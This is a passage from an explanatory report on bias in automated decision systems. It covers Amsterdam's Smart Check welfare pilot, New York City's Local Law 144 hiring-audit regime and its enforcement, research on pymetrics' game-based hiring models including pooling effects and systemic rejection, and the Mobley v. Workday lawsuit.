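The public record is still misleading. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use but omits why the city gave it up. The entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, still contains claims from before the pilot that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff.

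### The caseworkers were biased too

Amsterdam did something else that few organisations do before they automate a decision, and tested its existing process for bias. Caseworkers turned out to be biased as well, but not in the same direction as the first model:

| Who or what screened the applications | Nationality group more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
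| First model, in tests | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, in tests | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, in the live pilot | Dutch | Women |

When the city stopped the pilot, it went back to a process that its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals, the same groups that had fared worse in the pilot. Without the first row, this would look like a return to a neutral process. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, told the reporters that going back was also a decision, even if it didn't look like one.

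A biased model should be compared with caseworkers, although their bias wouldn't justify the model's. If caseworkers wrongly flagged 50 women and 40 men in every 1,000, and a model wrongly flagged 33 women and 27 men, the ratio between women and men would be about the same, but fewer people of both sexes would be investigated needlessly. The number of wrongful investigations therefore matters as much as how evenly they are distributed.

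### Did the checks work?

On one view, Amsterdam was a success because the city tested its model, found a problem that earlier tests had missed and stopped after a few months. In the childcare scandal, by contrast, officials had wrongly accused parents for six years. Some of the Amsterdam team wanted another 12 months to refine the model. Jiahao Chen, an AI ethics consultant, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than the humans they replace, and argued that finding a good solution takes trial and error.

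De Zwart and the Participation Council drew the opposite lesson. De Zwart thought the city had used every recommended tool on "fundamentally a bad idea", because the model judged people by data on others' past behaviour. He suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked whether the money would have been better spent on staff to talk to people in need. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit, takes a middle position and would allow profiling of welfare recipients only under strict conditions.

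The pilot supports the case for testing, mainly in real use, because the impact assessments, expert approvals and tests on old applications had all left the city confident enough to proceed. This model had poor training data and too low a threshold, so the pilot doesn't prove that no welfare model could be fair. But better data would not fully answer the Participation Council's objection. If 3 percent of applications are fraudulent, a model that flags 10 percent of them and catches every fraudulent one will still be wrong about fraud in seven flags out of ten. Some of those seven applications may contain honest mistakes worth correcting, so the objection depends partly on whether an investigation is a reasonable way to correct them.

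The council's distrust isn't unusual among people who receive benefits. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes a study in which people who did not receive benefits consistently overestimated how much recipients trusted AI in welfare decisions. Offering recipients a hypothetical right to appeal increased their trust only slightly. Officials are therefore better off asking recipients what they will accept, as Amsterdam did, but this does little good if the project goes ahead regardless of their answers.

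Amsterdam had the first four of the five links between a finding and a benefit. Stopping the pilot spared later applicants the model's mistakes, but it did nothing about the caseworkers' bias. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and then postponed it several times, according to the Pulitzer Center. Nobody appears to have published data on whether women and Dutch nationals now face fewer wrongful investigations than before Smart Check.

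## New York City's yearly bias audits for hiring tools

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain software in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, and to post the results. This is narrower than Amsterdam's approach, in which the city decided for itself what to test and which gaps were too large. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) calls Local Law 144 the first law to create a system of third-party algorithm audits.

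### What the law requires and leaves out

The law covers "automated employment decision tools", meaning software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defined that phrase in rules it finished in April 2023. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

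Whether the law applies depends on how an employer uses the software, as well as on the software itself. Suppose two companies buy the same résumé scorer. One gives the score 60 percent of the weight and a writing test 40 percent, and the other does the reverse. Only the first needs an audit, although the software is equally biased at both. According to Groves and colleagues, industry lobbying narrowed the law's definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt.

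An employer that does use a covered tool must:

- hire an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the tool, who calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined
- post a summary of the latest audit on its website
- tell applicants that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses

The notice must also explain how to ask for a different process, but the employer needn't offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

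If a tool passes or rejects applicants, the auditor compares selection rates. If it scores them, the auditor compares scoring rates, the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Employers rarely interview everyone in the top half, so this can understate the gap between groups. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and their scores follow bell curves of the same width, but the men's average is a fifth of a standard deviation higher. About 54 percent of the men and 46 percent of the women will score above the median, a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 10 percent of applicants, it will interview 11.7 percent of the men and 8.3 percent of the women, a ratio of 0.70, but the audit has to report only the 0.85.

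The law does not require audits to cover age, disability or religion. A tool that had learned age bias from employers like those in Neumark, Burn and Button's résumé experiment could be audited without anyone checking for that bias. The audit also does not test whether a tool predicts job performance, and software that picked applicants at random would get ratios close to 1.

Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. It allows an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 to post the figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

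### Why nobody knows how many employers comply

In autumn 2023, a few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell students acted as job seekers for Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024). They searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers checked the students' findings and asked the employers about anything the students had missed. Eighteen employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice, and only 11 had posted both.

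This doesn't mean that the other 373 employers broke the law by not posting an audit. Wright and colleagues list seven possible explanations. An employer might:

- use no such tool
- use one but not know about the law
- have decided that its tool falls outside the law
- still be looking for an auditor
- have had an audit and decided not to post it
- send its notices by email or post
- have put the documents where hardly anyone would find them

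Some of these are legal and some are not, but outsiders can't tell which are which. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

Of the 26 employers that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, but no outsider could check. One employer had posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the figures may differ for shops, warehouses and restaurants.

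The law is supposed to work partly by letting applicants avoid biased tools, which seems unrealistic given how hard the documents were to find. The students had an hour's training, yet they clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, often without finding one. An applicant who did find an audit would have nothing to compare it with, since no law makes employers disclose how biased their human recruiters are.

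### What the posted audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors and written by at least 11 auditing firms. Only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98 percent use software to track applicants. The law requires a new audit every year, but of 25 reports from 2023, they could find a 2024 successor for only 13. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

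The two studies' findings on how often the audits show a problem needn't conflict, because one counts individual impact ratios and the other counts whole audits. In Wright and colleagues' sample, nine of 386 impact ratios (2.3 percent) were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues report that 53 percent of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. The 13 distinct reports in the first study averaged about 30 ratios each. If 2.3 percent of ratios were low and were spread randomly across reports, about half of such reports would contain at least one. The samples differ, so this doesn't prove that the results agree.

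All the low ratios in the larger study appeared in comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none in comparisons by sex alone. In 41 percent of the sets of results with a low ratio, a non-white group's rate was less than four-fifths of the white rate. The rest showed no clear pattern. Some of the low ratios may be due to chance, because these comparisons often involve small groups.

The data behind the ratios is a bigger concern. Auditors can use records of real applicants or, if there are too few, invented test data. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. In one case the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so the audit didn't measure how the tool treats real people. In another, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

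Three-quarters of the reports used real records, but the rules let auditors pool records from many employers that use the same tool. An employer that already uses the tool is supposed to contribute its own records, according to Wright and colleagues, but those may be a tiny part of the pool. If an employer contributes 500 of 100,000 applications and passes 30 percent of its male applicants and 15 percent of its female ones, its ratio of female to male pass rates is 0.5, but its records would barely change the pooled ratio. Pooling different jobs can hide gaps in the same way.

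Gerchick and colleagues found signs of this in reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI Consulting wrote all of the reports, and many of their results were identical. Shared data is a plausible explanation, and the rules permit it, but an applicant to JetBlue can't tell from the company's report how the tool treats JetBlue applicants.

### How missing data can move a ratio across 0.8

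Applicants don't have to state their race or sex, and auditors exclude those who don't from the calculation. In 83 percent of the audits, race or sex data was missing for at least some applicants, and in several it was missing for far more people than it was available for.

To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rate that a group could have. If *a* people are known to belong to the group, the tool passed *s* of them, and the group of *x* other applicants is missing from the figures, then

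s / (a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The lower limit is the group's selection rate if all the missing applicants belong to the group and the tool rejected them. The upper limit is the rate if they all belong to the group and the tool passed them. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio.

Suppose a tool passes 500 of 1,000 white applicants and 180 of 400 Black applicants, and another 200 applicants didn't state their race. Holding the white rate at 50 percent gives these results:

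| Assumption about the 200 missing applicants | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 180/400 = 45% | 0.90 |
| All Black, all rejected | 180/600 = 30% | 0.60 |
| Same racial mix as the rest, so 57 are Black, and all 57 rejected | 180/457 = 39% | 0.79 |
| All Black, all passed | 380/600 = 63% | 1.27 |

In the last row, Black applicants would be the most selected group, and white applicants would have a ratio of 0.79. In the worst case, 51 missing applicants (3.5 percent of the total) would be enough to lower the Black applicants' ratio below 0.8.

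Among audits that included the number of applicants with missing demographic data, 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under the most extreme assumption. The figure was 28 percent if those applicants had the same demographic mix as the others. Neither percentage estimates how many tools are biased, since a tool is unlikely to reject everyone who leaves a box blank. But people who decline to state their race may well differ from those who state it, and an auditor who drops them cannot know whether the resulting ratio is too high or too low. Auditors could at least publish the pass rate of applicants with missing data, which they can calculate without knowing anyone's race.

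A separate rule lets auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The department adopted it because ratios based on a few people are unreliable, but a minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage. In a pool of 100,000 applications, an auditor could omit a group of 1,900 people, which is enough for a reliable estimate. Wright and colleagues found that employers had left out a fifth of all ratios under this rule, mostly for Indigenous groups.

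### The auditor's position

An auditor under Local Law 144 depends on the employer, which pays for the audit and decides whether to post it, and on the vendor, which usually holds the data and the model. But the law places no duties on vendors, partly because a city has little power over software companies based elsewhere. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 and found that auditors had enormous difficulty getting data from employers and vendors.

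Auditors still face pressure from clients despite the ban on a financial stake. They help clients work out whether the law covers a tool, so an audit firm may be advising a company on whether it needs the firm's own services. In nine of the interviews, people described the four-fifths rule as a flawed target they had to address to satisfy clients, although it isn't in the law. The interviewees also disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and the law does little to settle this.

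In its published reports, one auditor states whether each tool "passed", even when the audit lacks demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool. The firm's standards may be low, or its clients may not publish failed audits.

### Why an employer might keep a bad result to itself

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that, in their experience, many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule, which is hard to reconcile with only 2.3 percent of posted ratios being low. Before Wright and colleagues began their study, one employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. The employer didn't answer their questions, and it may simply have stopped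 using the tool.

Withholding a bad result makes financial sense. A ratio below 0.8 on a company's own website is evidence that a rejected applicant's lawyer or the EEOC can use. Breaking Local Law 144 carries a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day per violation, or at most $547,500 a year for a single violation, and a discrimination case can cost much more. The law doesn't make clear whether a violation is per tool, per applicant or per job posting, so the total fine could be higher. An employer that sees a 1 percent chance of paying the full $547,500 would expect to pay about $5,500 a year for not publishing, possibly less than the audit costs.

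The same reasoning discourages employers from testing their tools, because a company that never calculates its ratios has no bad results to hide. Federal agencies could have reduced this fear by promising some protection to employers that publish honestly, but they never did. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 requires notices rather than audits, but lets courts consider an employer's efforts to test for bias when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test for bias, but not to publish the results.

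Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place. This would stop employers from quietly replacing old results. It wouldn't catch employers that never report having a tool, so the agency would still have to investigate.

### How the city enforced the law

The city hardly investigated for the first two years. Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga told the city council in June 2025 that her department was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when it passed. She described an "education-first approach" and said that there had been few complaints (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, 2025).

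In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025. It called the enforcement "ineffective". The department had looked at 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, say these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so benefits from stricter enforcement.)

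All 32 companies came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of companies with published audits. The department therefore checked only companies that had at least tried to comply, and missed any that used a covered tool and posted nothing, which is a more serious violation and harder to find.

The department relied on complaints to find the rest, and it received two in the whole period, according to Hoodline (2026). When the Comptroller's staff tested the system by calling 311, the city's information line, 75 percent of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer. If real complaints were lost at the same rate, the two received would mean only about eight were made, so misrouting can't be the main reason for the low number. Applicants seldom know that software scored them, let alone how much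 weight the employer gave the score, so they have little basis for a complaint.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. It fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer checks of audits. It rejected the ones most likely to uncover employers that post nothing: studying why complaints were so rare, setting up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, and fully investigating the potential violations that the Comptroller had identified.

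A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over at the start of 2026. He had run consumer protection at the FTC, which brought the case against Rite Aid. His department has more money and a record number of authorised posts. His *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (2026), from May, lists settlements with delivery apps, fast-food franchisees and employment agencies, but nothing under Local Law 144. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October he set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws. *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert from the law firm WilmerHale, advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. No fine under Local Law 144 appears to have become public so far, but employers evidently have more reason to worry than they did under Mayuga.

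### What the law can claim, and whether it changed who gets hired

The law did create a market for audits and a public record where neither had existed. Researchers could expose the random scores and duplicate results only because employers had to publish something. Connecticut's legislators drew on laws like it when they wrote their own. The law also changed the practice of at least one company, which told Wright and colleagues that it has stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still uses them elsewhere.

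These gains are more useful to anyone designing the next law than to applicants. Clients choose their auditor and can withhold the result, which favors audit firms that give them little trouble. Nobody has compared the tool that the company dropped in New York with the recruiters who may have replaced it, so it is unclear which is more biased.

No published study appears to have measured the law's effect on who is hired. Wright and colleagues argue that null compliance makes it impossible to know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or only made it harder to monitor. Researchers would need hiring figures by race and sex from before and after July 2023, for employers that use covered tools and for similar employers outside the city. They can't get these figures from the posted audits, because the audits start when the law does and leave out employers that posted none. Of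 the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 86 percent didn't even give the date the employer first used its tool, which the law requires employers to disclose.

The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) calls for a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools, including automated employment decision tools, affect employees. A separate bill from May 2026 would set up an office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement.

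## One vendor's hiring tests used by 156 employers

New York's rules let auditors pool records from many employers that use the same tool. Research on one vendor, pymetrics, shows that pooling can hide adverse impact in particular positions. An academic team checked the company's software in 2020 and passed it. Another later analysed 4.2 million real applications to 156 employers and found adverse impact in dozens of positions.

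### From games to a recommendation

People who applied to a pymetrics client played 12 or 16 short online games, which the company used to measure traits such as trust, planning ability and willingness to take risks. Players couldn't win or lose, and the software recorded how they played.

To build a model for a job, pymetrics asked the client to have at least 50 current employees in that role play the same games. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues explain in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021) that the client rated these employees as high performers. The model learned how their play differed from that of other people in pymetrics' database. Its label was therefore whether someone belonged to a group the client already favoured. If managers had overrated men, the model could learn to select for the way men tended to play.

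The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1. Applicants above 0.5 got a "recommend" and those below got a "do not recommend", although some clients preferred finer grades. On average, 41.8 percent of applications were not recommended. Each position attracted about 2,400 applications, so recruiters probably never looked at most of the ones that weren't recommended.

Pymetrics tried to remove bias before it released a model. It tested each model on more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each group. It could release the model only if every group's impact ratio was above 0.8. Otherwise, its data scientists had to look for a version that relied on different features of play. If they found none that was both fair and accurate enough, the company did not release a model.

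### What the outside audit tested

Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern University audited this process in the summer of 2020. Theirs is the company-funded audit that Brookings described alongside HireVue's. They set out to answer five questions:

| Question | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule as the company's documents describe? | Yes, for five racial or ethnic groups and for men and women |
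| Do the models use race or sex as inputs? | No, and they don't use obvious proxies such as postcodes |
| Could a client get a biased model past the check by supplying corrupt data? | The auditors tried and failed |
| Could a careless or malicious employee release a biased model? | The software would allow it, but a checklist of over 100 questions and a second reviewer make it unlikely |
| Does the company's way of filling in missing game data distort the check? | No, other methods gave similar ratios |

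Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit, subject to the limits they set out. Four of the eight authors worked for pymetrics, though according to the paper they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

The audit's limits mattered more than its verdict. The auditors saw the code for seven finished models but had the data for only one, and spent most of their time on that one. They had agreed with pymetrics not to question its choice of the four-fifths rule or check combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games predict job performance, nor did they review the yearly tests that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use.

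They also could not confirm that the past players in the pre-release check resembled the people who would later apply for a particular job. They considered the yearly tests a reasonable safeguard, since pymetrics said it replaced any model that failed one, but they had no evidence of how well those tests worked.

### What pooling hid

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* supplies some of that evidence. It covers 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people for 1,746 positions between December 2018 and December 2022. Pymetrics provided the data and could ask the researchers to remove confidential information, but it couldn't veto their findings.

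When the researchers pooled all the applications, every racial group had an impact ratio above 0.8. The lowest of the four main groups' ratios was that of Black applicants, at 52.5/58.3, or 0.90. Pymetrics' own researchers had already published a reassuring pooled result. But the US guidelines are meant to show whether an employer discriminates in a particular job, so the researchers repeated the analysis for each position where at least 30 applicants had stated their race:

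| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.80%) | 1.56% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.46%) | 0.82% |

Running hundreds of significance tests will produce some false alarms, so the researchers used a stricter standard that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged positions to 5 percent. Without it, they would have flagged 136 positions for Black applicants instead of 82.

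A made-up example with two positions shows how a gap can disappear:

| Position | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 200 of 500 (40%) | 0.67 for Black applicants |
| Sales | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 300 of 500 (60%) | 0.83 for white applicants |
| Both pooled | 1,100 of 2,000 (55%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 0.91 for Black applicants |

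The analyst model fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin, and the difference is far too large to be due to chance (z ≈ 7). The pooled figures look fine even though Black applicants for analyst jobs are at a disadvantage.

Pooling results across jobs can even reverse a gap. Suppose one model recommends 80 percent of white applicants and 60 percent of Black applicants, and a stricter model for another job recommends 40 and 30 percent. Each model recommends Black applicants at 0.75 times the rate for white applicants. If 800 of 1,000 Black applicants apply for the first job and 200 for the second, while 200 of 1,000 white applicants apply for the first and 800 for the second, the pooled rates are 54 percent for Black applicants and 48 percent for white applicants. An auditor who saw only the pooled rates would think white applicants were at a disadvantage, even though both models favor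 them.

At the positions with adverse impact, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have been recommended if their groups had matched the recommendation rate of the most selected group. Roughly 20 of the 82 positions accounted for 80 percent of the effect on Black applicants, so pymetrics or a regulator could have addressed most of that effect by fixing those positions first.

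Nearly 44 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, a combination of race and sex that the 2020 audit had left out by agreement. Some of the increase comes from splitting each racial group by sex, which creates more groups, because the highest selection rate among many groups tends to be higher than the highest among few. Sex alone made little difference, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one.

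The two studies are compatible. Wilson and colleagues confirmed that pymetrics ran its check, which used past players from many jobs. A model with a ratio of 0.82 among those players could fall below 0.8 with slightly different applicants. This could happen even if the model had no data on race, because Wilson and colleagues had found that people in different racial groups often played differently. The yearly tests were supposed to catch such failures, but they either missed many of them or caught them only after pymetrics had scored thousands of people.

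### Rejected everywhere

Pymetrics saved each applicant's results from the 12 standard games and reused them for any other pymetrics job the person applied for within 330 days. An applicant who played badly once because they were tired or distracted could be hurt by those results at several employers. The researchers also found 42 models in use at more than one company, so a rejection by one company guaranteed a rejection by any other that used the same model.

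The researchers call it systemic rejection when someone gets no recommendation from any position they apply to. Some of this would happen even if positions had nothing to do with each other, so they calculated a baseline for comparison:

baseline = average, over all applicants, of r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ

Here k is the number of positions a person applied to, and each r is the rejection rate for one of those positions. If three positions have rejection rates of 40, 50 and 30 percent and the decisions are independent, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6 percent, of the people who applied to all three would be rejected every time.

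The observed rate was above the baseline for every number of applications. About 10 percent of people who applied to four positions got no recommendation, as did 4 percent of those who applied to ten. If every position had rejected the average 41.8 percent independently, only about one person in 6,000 would have been rejected for all ten. The paper's summary uses the figure for ten applications, but only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so that figure represents about 21 people. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it represents about 3,600 people.

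A correlation like this doesn't prove that the models were making the same mistakes, because accurate models built independently would also tend to reject the same weak candidates. The researchers had no separate measure of how good the applicants were, so they couldn't tell shared errors from shared accuracy.

They tried to get around this with data from the experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, which sent fictitious applications to 108 large companies. They treated applications with the same name and personal traits as coming from one person. Rejections closely matched the independence baseline. Employers ignored every application from 28.9 percent of the fictitious people with four applications, compared with a baseline of 33.3 percent. Across the whole dataset, the differences were no larger than chance would produce.

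The comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, which left few weak candidates for every employer to reject. Pymetrics' applicants were real people who differed from one another, so independent employers might also have repeatedly rejected some of them. The shared game results are better evidence that the vendor contributed to the pattern, because they give a specific reason why one person's scores would rise and fall together.

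The researchers also tested whether people could avoid rejection by applying more widely. Anyone with the models can use them to score people for jobs they never applied for. Pymetrics ran 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939 people. Each person received recommendations from at least 52 models.

Nobody applies for every job, so the researchers then limited each person to a more realistic set of models: those that had scored them, plus any that shared an applicant with one of those. These sets averaged 145 models per person, compared with the 1.23 that had actually scored each person. The researchers drew models at random from each set and counted how many people failed all of them. It took 25 models for that share to fall below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Since 0.1 percent of 939 people is less than one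 person, 25 is a rough estimate. It is also far more positions than most people try, since 84 percent of pymetrics' applicants applied to only one.

### How far the results reach

About 60 percent of applicants did not state their race. The researchers expect that this makes their counts too low, because many positions had too few applicants of known race to test. They are probably right about the number of people affected, but as with New York's audits, including the applicants whose race is unknown could raise or lower the ratio for any one position.

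The adverse impact might also be lawful. An employer could defend a model that recommends fewer Black applicants if the games predict job performance well. Neither study tested whether they do. Pymetrics showed Wilson and colleagues a confidential presentation on the question, and they urged the company to publish the results.

The data ends in 2022, a few months after another company bought pymetrics. It covers only one vendor, and tools that read résumés may behave differently. The applicants came from around the world, most often from London, so US law wouldn't apply to many of the positions that failed its test. The researchers also didn't see whom the employers hired.

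### Whether sharing an algorithm is a wrong of its own

Adverse impact on Black applicants is a familiar kind of harm. Systemic rejection is different because its victims may have nothing in common except low scores, and some philosophers doubt that it is a wrong at all. Hedden and Raghavan reject the idea that an applicant rejected by software never had a chance. They compare screening to a sports league, where a team that misses the playoffs still started the season with a chance of winning the title. They also think attention from a human reviewer is worth little to an applicant who doesn't get the job.

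The best reply is that it matters if the same people are rejected every time. One year of unemployment for each of ten people does less damage than ten years for one person. Hedden and Raghavan answer that separate algorithms can also reject the same person repeatedly. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, another ranks them C, B, A, and each hires its first choice. B gets no job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, B again gets no job. With a shared ranking, B would have been hired both years as the second choice.

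The example works, but their wider defence assumes that a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. They accept that people can't improve their prospects if one employer's scores go straight to the next, and they dismiss an algorithm that considers only fixed traits as a caricature. Pymetrics was closer to that caricature than they acknowledge, because taking a course or starting a new job couldn't change an applicant's game results for 330 days, although different models could weigh those results differently.

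Hedden and Raghavan describe another reply, from the philosopher Kathleen Creel, who also worked on the pymetrics study. She argues that people shut out by a shared system could reasonably object to it if a cheap alternative would shut out fewer people. She suggests that firms add some randomness to their screening. If each employer passed a random 5 percent of rejected applicants to a recruiter, someone with ten rejections would have about a 40 percent chance of having a recruiter read at least one of their applications. This wouldn't create any jobs, so Hedden and Raghavan could still say that it only changes who misses out. But it would cost employers little and let them check whether the software had wrongly rejected people.

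Hedden and Raghavan concede that several independent algorithms can together choose better candidates than one shared algorithm of the same quality. A vendor could get the same benefit by averaging many algorithms into one, though they aren't sure this is practical.

The pymetrics evidence shows that one vendor's scores can affect a person's applications to several employers, which is reason enough to let applicants retake a test. It doesn't show that sharing a vendor raises the number of people without work. It also supports Hedden and Raghavan's point that sharing a vendor can make discrimination easier to find, since one company's records let researchers check hundreds of positions at once.

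### The federal retreat

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination, a finding of adverse impact can start an investigation or support a lawsuit, but it doesn't decide the outcome of either. The EEOC would once have been the obvious body to follow up the pymetrics results, because it can demand records that rejected applicants never see.

That has become unlikely. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact law. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the EEOC's plan to rescind its guidelines go further. An executive order can't repeal Title VII, so people can still sue, but they have to find their own evidence and pay their own lawyers.

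*Mobley v. Workday*, the main US case on whether a vendor is liable for its hiring software, shows the EEOC's change of position. In April 2024, the agency filed a brief arguing that discrimination law could cover Workday, according to JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review* (2024). The brief relied partly on the EEOC's own guidance about AI and adverse impact, which has since disappeared, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

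### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that thousands of organisations use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onwards and every employer turned him down, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. His lawsuit accuses Workday of discriminating by race, age and disability.

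Workday argued that discrimination law covers employers, and that it only supplies software. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in July 2024, in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024). The law's definition of an employer includes an employer's "agent", and she held that Workday could be one if Mobley's allegations were true. According to Proskauer, this was because employers had allegedly handed over their traditional job of rejecting candidates or sending them to interview. Before the hearing, according to Epstein Becker Green, the court had asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold software that rejected all graduates of historically Black colleges. Without liability for agents, it might have been impossible to hold anyone liable in that case.

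Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the claim that it had discriminated on purpose. Her ruling only let the case go ahead. No court has decided whether Workday was its customers' agent or whether its software discriminated.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for people over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the company lost two more rulings in the summer of 2026. Lin let claims under California law continue because Workday has its headquarters there, and she refused to allow an early appeal of her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

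The plaintiffs have had less success getting evidence. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. PYMNTS reports that the company did have to hand over the historical data behind its bias audits. According to CDF Labor Law (2026), it doesn't have to produce its customers' applicant records, because its contracts make those records the customers' property.

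This ruling gives vendors a reason to run their bias tests through lawyers. That may encourage some testing, since testing is less risky for a company that can keep a bad result private. But people rejected by the software may never learn what the company found.

The next decision is whether applicants can sue as a group. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse classes that could include millions of people and to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says that:

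- there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined
- two different companies built the three features at issue, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to set them up
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data doesn't include it
- the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a challenged feature as from nearly 500 that didn't

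The last argument proves little, because people who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly have been rejected everywhere. A proper test would compare success rates for older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

The point about customers' settings is harder to answer, and the pymetrics study partly supports it. If adverse impact varies by position, a court has reason to examine each position separately. That may be the most accurate way to measure the harm, but it may also make the harm hardest to remedy, because few rejected applicants could afford to sue over one position. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

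### What happened to the applicants

The pymetrics study clearly had the first three of the five links. Researchers did the work, found the problem and reported it to the vendor. Their agreement gave pymetrics time to start fixing any problems before publication and have its efforts described in the paper, but the paper describes no such efforts.

Nobody appears to have reconsidered the affected applicants or measured whether later applicants fared better. Checking would now be difficult because the researchers' access to the data ended on 31 December 2025, and the agreement required them to delete the data within a day of the agreement's expiry. They worry that their findings will discourage other vendors from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access.

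## Meta's housing ads: four years under a court-supervised fairness target

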